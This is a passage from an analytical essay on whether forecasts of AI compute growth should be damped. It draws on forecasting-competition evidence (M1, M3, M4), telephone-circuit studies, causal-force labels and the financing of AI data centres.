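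Growth could also slow gradually as investments get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors unsure of their returns will expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the results of each stage before paying for the next. Larger stages also take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment may require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Tenfold growth per stage is 10× a year if a stage lasts one year, 3.2× if it lasts two and 1.8× if it lasts four. A damped curve would describe this slowdown well. Epoch AI's best guess was that longer lead times would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

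Growth since then has mostly been faster than the essay expected. The essay estimated from OpenAI's spending that the company's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that this spending was growing threefold a year, and Anthropic's fourfold. Companies have also found ways to build faster. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest site by January 2028.

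### Dependence on outside money

AI companies have been spending far more than they earn. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, based on late-year projections, and its revenue at $4.5 billion. Investors covered the difference, and they can change their minds faster than customers do. Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue spends $20 billion on compute. If its revenue grows by 50% but investors refuse to put in any more money, it can spend at most $15 billion on compute the next year, at least a quarter less than before.

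So far investors have been willing to provide money ahead of revenue growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, under a programme the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Much of the money was arranged before revenue jumped in 2026, which counts against the idea that investors wait for results at each stage. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The Information, by contrast, describes capital as the emerging bottleneck, with a gigawatt of capacity costing as much as $50 billion.

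The terms of the debt show that the lenders were worried Anthropic might stop paying. They charged 5.75% on the largest part of the chip loan, which has first claim on repayment and a promise from the chip designer Broadcom to cover most losses if Anthropic defaults. They wanted 8.5% on the part with neither protection. Google gives similar support for the data centres. Broadcom and Google both profit from the AI boom, so a general loss of confidence in AI would weaken them along with Anthropic.

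If outside funding ran out, spending that had been growing at a constant percentage rate would abruptly slow or fall. If it then stayed flat, a damped forecast made beforehand would match actual spending on at most one date.

Installed compute can keep growing after spending levels off, because new chips add to older ones that are still running. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has been tripling every year, as it did in 2025, and spending then stays flat while chips keep improving 1.5-fold a year. Ignoring old chips that wear out, the stock would grow 2.0-fold in the first year, 1.75-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, so its growth would slow gradually even though spending stopped growing abruptly. If spending instead halved and stayed there, the stock's growth would drop to 1.5-fold immediately. The stock keeps growing in both cases, so a forecaster should damp its growth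 towards a positive rate rather than zero.

### Three horizons

How far ahead a forecast reaches determines which of these mechanisms matter, and each horizon calls for a different φ:

| Capacity | Rough dates | What supports the trend | φ on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | to the end of 2028 | Building work, signed leases and loans | Close to 1 |
| Planned | 2029 to 2030 | Sites, permits, budgets and rivalry | Below 1, probably above the 0.4–0.6 of ordinary firms |
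| Not yet financed | 2031 onwards | The revenue loop alone | Lower and falling with scale, unless β is near or above 1 |

For capacity under construction, a forecaster can count the sites and hardly needs a trend. φ should be close to 1, provided that construction starts have kept up their past growth. Cancellations are possible, since the lenders behind Anthropic's chips release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Companies can also devote a larger fraction of their compute to training, which Epoch AI thought could sustain fivefold growth in training compute for another one or two years even if total compute slowed.

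Planned capacity is much easier to abandon. *Time-To-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* found that American projects between 1999 and 2010 spent an average of 17 months in planning, or more than 28 months when weighted by cost. Adding two years for construction gives the dates in the table. *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* models planning as a phase that uses few resources, so a company that drops a project during planning loses little. The partners in the Broadcom deal intend it to be the first of a series supporting more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, but that intention is a much weaker commitment than a loan.

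Beyond that, no construction lag or signed contract sustains the trend. Growth will fade if β is well below 1 and could speed up if β is above 1. The size of the investment also makes a break in the trend more likely each year, unless AI enlarges the economy that has to pay for it.

The usual way of choosing φ suits this pattern poorly because it relies on one-step errors. In a yearly series, one step is one year, which is well within the construction period. The fitted φ will therefore tend to be close to 1, and forecasting software will apply the same value to 2031 and beyond.

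## What the forecasting competitions found about damping

Damping is popular because of comparisons between Holt's straight-line method, applied on the ordinary scale, and the same method with the damping parameter φ added. Each comparison used hundreds or thousands of series.

### The 1,001 series of the first competition

Gardner and McKenzie's 1985 comparison best isolates the effect of damping, because their two methods differed only in φ. They used 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly series, mostly company sales, industry sales and national economic figures. For each series they removed the seasonal pattern, chose the parameters that gave the smallest squared one-step errors, and forecast the held-back values once, without updating. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% without.

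| Steps ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, straight line | Median error, damped | Median error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 10.9% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 14.1% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| All | 16.2% | 18.1% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Damping's reduction in mean error grows from almost nothing at two steps ahead to about three percentage points at 12 and 18. The yearly forecasts go only six steps ahead and the quarterly ones eight, so the results at 12 and 18 steps come only from monthly series. The largest gains from damping were therefore in forecasts 12 to 18 months ahead.

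The medians differ much less than the means, and at four and six steps the straight line has the lower median. This suggests damping helped little on a typical series and mainly prevented some very large overshoots, as a hedge should. But damping could also cause large misses. FORSYS, which damped every series, had one of the best median errors in the competition but a poor mean, because a few errors were extremely large.

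The choice of starting values affected accuracy more than damping did. The competition's organisers had reported an error of 22.9% for Holt's method, and Gardner and McKenzie cut this to 18.1% just by choosing the starting level and trend differently. The organisers' procedure often produced negative starting forecasts, which distorted the fit. If the damped method had been compared with the organisers' figure, damping would have appeared to reduce the error by 6.7 percentage points instead of 1.9. However, Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, describes a 1991 re-examination of the same series that found the choice of starting values made little difference to average accuracy.

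Gardner and McKenzie also looked separately at 111 of the series. Most of the 20 yearly series had strong trends, and the fitting procedure chose a φ below 1 for only about a fifth of them, so the two methods were about equally accurate. Trends in the quarterly and monthly series were far more erratic. The procedure damped more than 70% of those, and accuracy improved. The procedure thus damped erratic trends more often than strong ones, as it should, although a fifth of the yearly series is only four. In a follow-up, *Seasonal Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trends* (1989), they found that damping also helped methods that model the seasonal pattern directly, again mostly at long horizons.

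### Trends that had already faded

When Gardner and McKenzie later fitted the damped method to the 3,003 series of the third competition, M3, yearly series no longer looked like an exception. The fitting procedure chose some damping for 71% of them when the starting values came from the first five observations, and for 57% when they came from the whole record. The corresponding shares for monthly series were 93% and 78%.

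These percentages count every φ below 1, so a series with a φ of 0.99 counts as damped even though its forecast is almost a straight line for several years. They also combine two quite different situations:

| Fitted form, yearly M3 series | Start from first five values | Start from all values |
|---|---|---|
| Trend that new data keep updating, damped | 26% | 12% |
| Early trend that only fades, with no updating | 45% | 45% |
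| Trend without damping | 29% | 43% |

In the middle row, the method takes a trend from the starting values and multiplies it by φ every year through the whole record. If φ is 0.8, only about 4% of the original trend is left after 14 years. The forecast is almost flat because growth had nearly stopped by the time the forecast began. Gardner and McKenzie say this behaviour may seem strange but is common in the M3 data. For these series, damping describes a slowdown that has already happened, which is much easier to detect than a future slowdown in a trend that has not yet slowed.

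The share of damped series is also a poor guide to how much damping helps. The two sets of starting values led to different choices about whether to damp 14% of all the M3 series, but the average errors were almost the same, at 13.5% and 13.8%.

These errors use a different measure, the symmetric percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value. The best method in M3 on this measure was Theta, which keeps half of the fitted slope at every horizon. Hyndman lists Theta's published error as 13.0%, against 13.6% for the organisers' version of the damped trend.

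### M4 and its 100,000 series

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*, compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Sekitani and Murakami (2022), in *Framework for Comparing Accuracy of Time-Series Forecasting Methods*, recalculated the results of the standard methods. Their table also includes the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which for yearly data divides the average miss by the average year-to-year change in the known part of the series. For the 23,000 yearly series, with forecasts up to six years ahead, the results were:

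| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| No change from the last value | 16.3% | 3.74 |
| Smoothed level, no trend | 16.4% | 3.74 |
| Holt's straight line | 16.4% | 3.58 |
| Damped trend | 15.2% | 3.41 |
| Average of the smoothed level, Holt and damped forecasts | 14.8% | 3.29 |
| Theta | 14.4% | 3.23 |

Damping reduced Holt's error by 7% on sMAPE and 5% on MASE. With each frequency weighted by its number of series, the sMAPE over all 100,000 series was 12.7% for the damped trend, 13.8% for Holt and 13.6% for a forecast of no change (with seasonal adjustment where needed). Extending every trend in a straight line, as Holt does, was therefore slightly less accurate than ignoring trends.

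The best simple forecasts projected some growth, but less than the full trend. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, tested their own method, which halved the trend, on the yearly data that entrants had received. Its error (sMAPE) was 4% lower than that of a no-change forecast when they forecast only the last year, and 25% lower when they forecast the last six. Keeping some of the trend therefore helped more at longer horizons, and Gardner and McKenzie had found that removing some of it did too.

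Researchers still use these methods as benchmarks. Gardner concluded in a 2005 review that nobody had reliably improved on fitting a damped trend to every series, even by choosing a method for each series individually. *The R codes*, which reproduces results that Sbrana and Silvestrini published in 2024, includes both Holt and the damped trend in its comparison on yearly M4 data. Moudiki (2025) used Theta as the benchmark for new variants of Theta, and found the variants highly competitive on data that included the yearly M4 series.

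### Halving a growth rate

Castle and colleagues propose several general principles for economic forecasting, and the first is to dampen trends and growth rates. They argue that methods that assume a stable process are unreliable because economic series undergo small shocks all the time and large ones occasionally, from causes such as financial crises and policy changes.

To understand why Theta does well, they reduced it to a simpler method. It takes the average change per period over the known data, halves it, and adds a small correction based on the latest error. They applied the method to logarithms for about 97% of the yearly M4 series, so in practice it halves the growth rate:

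log of forecast h steps ahead = log of last value + h × (average log growth ÷ 2) + correction

On yearly M4 data this gave an sMAPE of 13.6% and a MASE of 3.05, both better than anything in the table above. They devised the method after the contest, when the outcomes were known, so the comparison slightly favors it. On yearly M3 data its sMAPE was 16.1%, compared with 16.7% for ordinary Theta. Ordinary Theta's sMAPE fell to 16.0% when they applied it to the logarithms of the data.

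Using logarithms generally makes these forecasts higher. Suppose a series has risen from 20 to 100 over 20 years. The average yearly change is 4, so halving the trend on the ordinary scale adds 2 a year and reaches 112 after six years. The average growth rate is 8.4%, and halving the trend on the logarithmic scale gives about 4.1% a year, which reaches 127. Ignoring the small correction, the logarithmic version is higher whenever the series has changed over the known period. The most accurate of these halved trends therefore forecast more growth than the ordinary-scale versions.

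None of these comparisons included a full, undamped growth rate on the logarithmic scale, which is what AI forecasters usually extrapolate. They show that a halved growth rate beats a halved straight line, but not that it beats an exponential trend. Unlike a damped growth rate, a halved one stays the same at every horizon. Halving the growth rate of training compute on that scale would immediately cut growth from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, and would cut the five-year forecast from 3,125 times today's level to 56 times.

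Other results in the paper suggest that such a large fixed cut works poorly for strong trends. Castle and colleagues compared the halved growth rate with Cardt, a method that averages it with two models fitted to each series and then refits the result. Cardt also damps growth but can adapt more to the data. In simulated series with average growth of 3% a year, Cardt's MASE was 6% lower than the halved growth rate's. The advantage rose to 16% when average growth was 5%, and to 20% with growth still at 3% but roughly half the noise.

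The difference was even larger when they replaced each yearly M4 series with its running total. A running total of positive numbers always rises, so its trend is strong and fairly steady. The world's stock of AI chips has a similar trend if few chips wear out. Halving the growth rate gave an sMAPE 47% lower than forecasting no change, and Cardt's was 77% lower.

### Taylor's damped exponential trend

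The closest match in the competition literature to damping an AI trend is the damped ratio trend, which James Taylor introduced in *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* (2003). Taylor noted the argument that more real series grow by ratios than by fixed amounts. Even if that is true, Holt's straight line is probably safer when software applies one method to a large batch of series, because it forecasts less growth. Damping the ratio was a way to reduce the risk of forecasting too much growth.

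Taylor tested the method on the monthly M3 series and reported encouraging results at a range of horizons compared with the established smoothing methods. In his review, Gardner called the method the most important practical advance in exponential smoothing since 1985.

Still, monthly business data are a mild test of an exponential trend. Suppose a series stands at 100 and grows by 1% a month. After 18 months, the longest horizon in the test, the forecasts are:

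| Forecast | Undamped | Damped, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scale | 118.0 | 107.6 |
| Logarithmic scale | 119.6 | 107.9 |

The choice of scale makes little difference for these series, so the good results of Taylor's method on them are weak evidence of how well it would forecast fivefold growth.

The shape of the forecast is different too. Gardner points out that Taylor's forecasts can curve upwards at first, run nearly straight or flatten from the start, although they all level off eventually. With φ = 0.9, the forecast increases shrink from the first step if growth is below about 13% per period, as it is for most business series. If growth is fivefold a year, as it is for training compute, the yearly increases keep getting larger for about 25 years.

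### Whether the error measure favours damping

Ordinary percentage error favours low forecasts, which may have helped damping in the 1985 test, but sMAPE has the opposite bias. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 150 and 50 both miss by 50, but the sMAPE is 40% for the high forecast and 67% for the low one.

Castle and colleagues measured these biases by simulating series that vary randomly around a fixed average. They asked how far a forecaster who repeats the last value should shift it to get the best score:

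| Average of the series (standard deviation 1) | Best shift for MAPE | Best shift for sMAPE | Best shift for MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.64 | +0.57 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −0.11 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

In a very noisy series, minimising percentage error requires cutting the forecast far too much. When the noise is only a tenth of the average, MAPE and sMAPE bias the forecast by about 1% of the level, in opposite directions. MASE causes almost no bias in either case.

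Damping beat Holt on all three measures. One of them, sMAPE, penalizes low forecasts more than high ones, so percentage error's bias toward low forecasts can't explain the result. That bias can affect close contests, though. In Hyndman's rescoring of M3, Theta had the best sMAPE and MASE of the original entries, but the commercial program ForecastX was very slightly ahead on ordinary percentage error.

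For a trend as steep as AI's, the choice of error measure would matter far more. In the earlier example of fivefold growth that could stop in any year, percentage error favoured a forecast of no growth, but sMAPE favours the straight line on the logarithmic scale. sMAPE can never exceed 200%, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 100 scores 196%, not much worse than the 164% for a factor of ten. Because enormous errors add so little extra penalty, the forecaster does best by predicting the single most likely outcome. A method that never damps could win a contest on series like this one, and so could a method that forecasts no growth, depending on which standard measure the organisers chose.

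### From competition series to AI trends

Castle and colleagues found that the yearly M4 data closely matched simulated series that grew by about 3% a year on average. Starting from 100, a straight line with that growth reaches 118 after six years, the longest horizon for yearly data. With φ = 0.9, the damped forecast is 113. For training compute growing fivefold a year, a straight line on the logarithmic scale reaches 15,625 times today's level after six years, and the damped forecast reaches about 890 times. These two compute forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 18, whereas the forecasts compared in the competitions usually differed by a few per cent.

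Damping may have improved the M4 forecasts even if growth in those series did not generally fade much. In the simulation, each series has its own growth rate, which never fades. Random shocks move the level, and about 1% of observations bring an unusually large one. This process reproduces the main features of the yearly M4 data, so growth in the real series may have behaved similarly. Damping could still have won because Holt's estimate of the trend partly reflects recent random shocks. If that was the main reason, the result should apply to an AI trend only to the extent that its measured growth rate is noisy. The many faded trends in the M3 data support the other explanation, that growth itself often fades. The accuracy tables can't distinguish between the two explanations because straight-line forecasts would be too steep under either.

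The competitions also could not test what a forecaster should do when the cause of growth is known. Armstrong and Lusk explain in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* that the first contest included only methods that extrapolate past values, because no data on causes were available. M4 hid the names and dates of the series, and Castle and colleagues note that this ruled out any use of subject knowledge. Hiding them also made it hard to use one series to forecast another, such as chip orders to forecast computing capacity.

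The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of series, because series from the same period share the same booms and recessions and so are not independent tests. Castle and colleagues found that the rankings of methods changed about as much from one test year to another in M4 as in M3, although M4 had 23,000 yearly series and M3 had 645. When they removed the last year from the yearly M3 data, the halved growth rate overtook the logarithmic version of Theta. Nearly half of the yearly M4 series ended in 2008 or 2009, so their forecasts covered the years after the financial crisis. A general slowdown in those years would have made straight-line forecasts too high in thousands of series.

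The most accurate method also depends on the type of series. *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* reports that the best method for a fairly uniform set of telecommunications series was less accurate than damped smoothing on the 1,001 series of the first competition.

M4's most accurate method for yearly data combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained on many series together, which let it learn how such data usually behave. Castle and colleagues tested it on simulated yearly data and measured a MASE of 3.00, compared with 3.24 for Cardt and 4.46 for a forecast of no change. When they trained it on each series separately, its MASE rose to 4.29, so it lost most of its advantage over the no-change forecast. Forecasters of AI compute don't have thousands of similar series from which to learn how often such growth fades.

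A retailer with 10,000 products can accept a rule that badly underestimates a few fast-growing ones if it lowers the average error. A planner who needs only a forecast of AI compute has no other forecasts to offset a large miss. The handful of strongly trending yearly series in Gardner and McKenzie's small sample are a closer comparison to AI compute, and the fitting procedure left most of them undamped.

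## Tests on series whose cause was known

Steady trends that specialists understand are uncommon in the competition data, but one published collection has many of them. In *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, Robert Fildes and colleagues tested damping on 261 monthly series from one American state. Each series counts the telephone circuits of one type in service in one locality. About two-thirds of the series fell steadily, and people who knew the business expected the decline to continue. The damped trend did worse than Holt's straight line on the ordinary scale, the reverse of the usual competition result.

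### Telephone circuits in steady decline

Each series covers 71 months. Fildes and colleagues forecast up to 18 months ahead from five starting points, the earliest after 23 months of data and the latest after 53.

The most accurate method was *robust trend*, which two other researchers had developed for telephone data. It starts from the last value and adds the same amount every month. Apart from some complicated adjustments, that amount is the median of the past monthly changes. Suppose the changes were −10, −12, −9, −11 and then +60 because of a recording error. Their average is +3.6, so a forecast based on it would show growth, but their median is −10.

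Holt's method beat the damped trend so unexpectedly that the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong called for a replication. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008), in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*, attempted one and cut the damped trend's average error from 9.72% to 6.84% in three steps. A finer search for the best parameters reduced it to 7.82%. About a quarter of the series had risen before they began to fall, and discarding their data from before the turn reduced the error to 7.24%. Finally, they fitted the method by absolute instead of squared errors, which gave a few extreme values less influence.

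They also tried smoothing with a fixed drift, which updates the level each month but chooses one slope for the whole record and never changes it. The average percentage errors were:

| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | Average, 1–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust trend (1998) | 1.11 | 3.95 | 7.54 | 11.80 | 6.19 |
| Holt (1998) | 1.36 | 5.28 | 9.82 | 15.05 | 8.05 |
| Damped trend (1998) | 1.35 | 5.77 | 12.29 | 19.00 | 9.72 |
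| Fixed drift (2008) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 7.56 | 11.73 | 6.23 |
| Damped trend (2008) | 1.24 | 4.35 | 8.33 | 12.98 | 6.84 |
| Holt (2008) | 1.26 | 4.76 | 9.00 | 13.83 | 7.37 |
| Theta (2008) | 1.25 | 4.76 | 9.32 | 14.25 | 7.57 |

Two-thirds of the improvement in the damped trend came from the finer parameter search, so software settings largely explain its poor results in 1998. The good results for Holt's method are also partly in doubt, because at two of the five starting points Gardner and Diaz-Saiz could not reproduce the published errors for Holt's method and got figures almost a percentage point higher.

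Once both methods were fitted well, damping beat Holt's method even on these steady trends. But the undamped fixed drift beat damping, with an error about 9% lower on average. Holt's method can keep revising its trend as new data arrive, and when the true trend is steady, most revisions only add noise. Damping limits the error from a bad revision, but a fixed drift avoids it because the slope isn't revised. A straight line therefore did best when its slope was estimated from the whole relevant record. People who forecast AI growth by fitting a single line to several years of data are doing something closer to the fixed drift than to Holt's method, although they fit the line on a logarithmic scale.

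Theta, which halves the fitted slope, had done very well on the mixed series of M3 and M4. On the telephone data, its error was more than 20% higher than the error of forecasts that used the full drift.

There are reasons to discount the fixed drift's win a little. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz chose the method after plotting the series, when the outcomes had been available for years. Percentage errors favour low forecasts, and the undamped forecast is the lower one when a series is falling. Losing the same number of circuits every month also takes no more effort each time, whereas fivefold growth in compute needs ever larger sums.

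### How far the telephone result extends

Armstrong complained in *Commentary on "Generalizing About Univariate Forecasting Methods"* (1998) that the telephone study did not fully describe when one method should be expected to beat another. Readers therefore had little basis for applying its findings elsewhere. *Commentaries on "generalizing about univariate forecasting methods"* (Armstrong, Koehler and colleagues, 1998) includes a reply from Fildes and his co-authors. They accepted that dividing the series into more groups could be useful, but when they tried one division Armstrong had proposed, based on how well the long-term and recent trends agreed, it did not help.

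Robust trend projects a fixed slope, which makes its forecasts worse when a series has no real trend. *Forecasting International Bandwidth Capability* (Madden and Coble-Neal, 2005) tested it on 58 daily series of internet traffic that had no lasting trend. The method's average error rose from almost nothing one day ahead to 48% at 60 days, and by 12 days ahead it was already less accurate than a forecast of no change.

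Even a statistically clear trend may not justify an undamped forecast. In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) argued that forecasters should examine the features of each series before deciding to be cautious. But when they compared standard methods on 998 monthly M3 series, the damped trend was the most accurate overall. On seasonal and trending series, only damping and ARIMA (a family of models that predict a series from its own past values and errors) beat a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change.

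A second set of telephone data appears to favour straight lines much more strongly, but the evidence is poor. *Forecasting Telecommunications Data with Linear Models* (Madden and Tan, 2007) used the 149 telecommunications series in M3, of which 143 were falling. For the monthly series, the median error 18 months ahead was 8.3% for Holt's method and 17.2% for the damped version. But the paper is a preliminary draft, and it reports an average error of 412% for the damped method at the same horizon, which suggests that something went wrong in the fitting.

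### Labels for the causes of a trend

The telephone study showed that a steady trend can justify a straight line, but it did not use knowledge of causes directly. Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, found a simple way to do so. A forecaster who knows something about the subject judges which way the causes, taken together, are pushing the series, and picks one of five labels:

| Label | Direction of the causes | Example | What to do with a rising trend |
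|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up, whatever the past trend | Sales of an actively marketed product | Extend it in full |
| Decay | Down, whatever the past trend | Cost of making a technical product | Largely ignore it |
| Supporting | The same way as the past trend | Possibly house prices | Extend it in full |
| Opposing | Against the past trend | Stocks of goods in a warehouse | Largely ignore it |
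| Regressing | Towards a known average | A player's batting average | Ignore it if it leads away from the average |

Holt's method treats every series as "supporting", since it extends any trend in either direction. Yet Armstrong and Collopy found no clear case of supporting forces. If they are right, straight-line forecasts often work because some outside cause, such as rising incomes, happens to push the same way as the trend, not because the trend sustains itself.

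They tested the labels on 126 yearly series from the first M-competition. Each of them labelled every series independently, and one did so twice, about three months apart. They managed to label 104 series, 79 of them clearly. They then gave the labels to a forecasting program with 99 rules for weighting four simple forecasts. When the causes and the trends point the same way, the program doesn't damp and puts no weight on a forecast of no change. When the causes are unknown, it does some of both. The median errors six years ahead were:

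| Series | All causes set to "unknown" | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| 79 with clear causes | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| 25 with unclear causes | 13.0% | 13.9% |

One year ahead, the labels made almost no difference for the clear series (2.88% against 2.85%). This is to be expected, since causes have less time to act over one year than over six.

Of the clear series, 92% had the label "growth" and 96% were rising, so for most of them, using the label stopped the program from damping the trend. This is the closest test in this literature of the claim that a known cause justifies a straight line. Errors were 14% lower at six years, which supports the claim. Some of the gain may have come from other rules, because the labels also affected the program's estimate of the current level. Hindsight may also have helped, since the outcomes were already known when the two researchers chose the labels.

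A good damped forecast can do nearly as well without any labels. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, compared the two methods on 90 of the series. The damped trend's error was slightly lower one year ahead (2.8% against 3.0%) but higher six years ahead (14.8% against 11.9%). These figures are averages of the medians from three groups of series, and in one group the damped trend was also better at six years. Gardner concluded that neither method was consistently more accurate, though the labels might have an advantage in the long term.

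General Motors' sales were one of the series on which the damped trend did badly. Sales had fallen by 10% over the last six years of known data, so the method forecast a further decline, but they then grew by 250%. No value of φ between 0 and 1 would have turned the forecast decline into growth. In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) corrected the last known value for a 1970 strike at the company, used a ratio trend and got a better forecast than methods such as Holt's.

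### Trends that run against their causes

Armstrong and Collopy's simplest rule is to ignore a trend that contradicts its causes, such as falling sales of a product whose market is expanding. In 84 of the 126 series, the trend and the causes agreed, and Holt's error was about half that of a no-change forecast. In the 20 series where the trend and the causes conflicted, Holt's median error six years ahead was 19.9%, against 11.9% for no change. But when Armstrong and Collopy averaged the ratio of the two errors in each of these 20 series, Holt's error was 10% lower at six years, although it was higher at one.

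They then applied the rule to four more data sets and found that ignoring contrary trends helped in all of them:

| Contrary trends in | Horizon | Forecasts | Holt's median error | No-change median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese epidemics | 6 years | 95 | 133% | 72% |
| Product sales | 6 years | 32 | 28% | 18% |
| US Navy personnel | 18 quarters | 535 | 20% | 13% |
| Economic and population series | 6 years | 61 | 36% | 16% |

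Three-quarters of these forecasts come from the Navy data, where Armstrong and Collopy had no information about individual cases and treated every trend as contrary. Those results show that staffing levels were hard to extrapolate, but provide little evidence about the value of knowing causes. In ordinary economic series, only about a fifth of the trends were contrary, so the rule cut total error at six years by about 9%.

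The epidemics are the most relevant to AI, because their early growth causes more growth and later meets resistance. Armstrong and Collopy stopped extending the trend as soon as its yearly change began to shrink. This almost halved the error, but the typical forecast was still off by 72%. They knew how epidemics end but could not predict the level at which the numbers would settle.

### Forecasts of spending on computers

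An early dispute about investment in technology concerned American spending on information systems. In *An Integrative Model of Information Systems Spending Growth*, Gurbaxani and Mendelson (1990) attributed this spending to the spread of new technology and the falling price of computing. Technology spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain, while falling prices create new demand. They found that spending followed an S-curve early on but then grew exponentially. A forecaster who had fitted only the S-curve would have expected a slowdown, but falling prices kept spending growing.

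Gurbaxani and Mendelson also concluded that their model would forecast better than a simple linear trend. In *Principles for Examining Predictive Validity*, Collopy, Adya and Armstrong (1994) thought that the original test had favoured the model. They tested its forecasts on data not used to fit it, and compared them with those of well-established methods over an adequate number of forecasts. Including prices mattered, as Gurbaxani and Mendelson had said, but simple trend extrapolation was more accurate than the full model.

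A reply, *Research Report—Modeling vs. Forecasting*, argues that the model was mainly meant to explain spending, so forecasting accuracy is the wrong test of it. The reply also disputes that linear trends suit this kind of spending. That objection is fair for long horizons if spending was growing exponentially.

The case supports extending a technology trend whose causes are still operating, but it covers only one national series, and the dispute was not about damping. The case also shows that identifying the right causes doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The forecaster still has to estimate how strongly each cause acts and predict how it will change, which Armstrong and Collopy note can be harder than predicting the series itself.

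### Which label fits AI compute

Armstrong and colleagues use computer sales as a standard example of "growth", and list rising incomes, better products, more software and lower prices among the causes. Growth in AI compute has similar causes, along with rivalry between the companies that buy it. A forecaster who labelled AI compute "growth" would extend the trend without damping.

But "growth" only gives a direction. It would be correct whether training compute kept growing fivefold a year or slowed to 10% a year. For a business series that grows by a few per cent, the direction is a large part of the forecast. Few people doubt that training compute will rise, and the disagreement is about how fast.

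"Regressing" describes the amount of compute poorly, since no one expects it to return to a past average. It fits the growth rate much better, because fivefold growth is far above what almost any industry sustains. The same data can therefore be labeled "growth" for the amount and "regressing" for the rate, and the scheme doesn't specify which of the two to extrapolate.

AI revenue pays for more compute, which brings in more revenue, so AI is also a candidate for the "supporting" label that Armstrong and Collopy could not find a clear use for. "Supporting" and "growth" lead to the same forecast while compute is rising, but to different forecasts after a fall. A forecaster who chose "growth" would expect a recovery and discount the decline, while one who chose "supporting" would expect lower revenue to cause further cuts in compute.

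Applied to training compute that is growing fivefold a year, the labels give very different forecasts:

| Label | Treatment of the trend | Compute after five years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth or supporting | Extend in full on the logarithmic scale | 3,125 |
| Unknown | Damp moderately (here φ = 0.9) | about 380 |
| Regressing, for the growth rate | Fade towards 1.5-fold a year (ρ = 0.8) | about 190 |
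| Opposing | Ignore | 1 |

Under the label "unknown", the program would also give some weight to a forecast of no change, which would lower its forecast further. "Unknown" is a reasonable choice for the later years, because labels improved accuracy only when the two researchers agreed on them, and forecasters disagree about how long rapid growth can last. A label can also change with the horizon, since "growth" is easier to defend for data centres already under construction than for ones nobody has financed.

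Another option is to split the series into parts with different causes. Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, did this for 12 yearly series, including sales of personal computers. The method should work if each part has consistent causes and the forecaster can predict it fairly accurately. Splitting cut the median error by more than half in the nine series that met these conditions at least partly, and made little difference in the other three.

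For training compute, a forecaster could extend the 1.5-fold yearly growth in chip performance per dollar in full and damp only the growth in spending. With φ = 0.9, the five-year forecast would be about 70% higher than if the forecaster damped the whole trend. But spending is no easier to predict than compute, so AI meets the conditions only in part. Errors in the two forecasts also multiply, so if both are 20% too high, the forecast for compute is 44% too high.

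## How long growth lasted in other technologies and investment booms

A forecaster who damps the trend in spending but not the trend in chip performance per dollar assumes that costs will keep falling for longer than investment keeps rising. The history of other technologies mostly supports this. Many costs have fallen at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades. Investment in British railways in the 1840s and in American telecommunications around 2000 rose steeply, then fell by half or more within a few years.

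### Costs that fall by a steady percentage

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested whether simple formulas could have predicted the costs of 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors. They used every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of figures on both cost and production. The longest record covered 39 years. Using a method called hindcasting, they fitted the formulas at each point in a record to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

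Of the six formulas they tried, two matter most here:

Moore's law: cost = a × e^(−m × time)

Wright's law: cost = b × (total produced so far)^(−w)

Moore originally made a prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. In the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other formulas tested used yearly production, a one-year delay, or a combination of predictors. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

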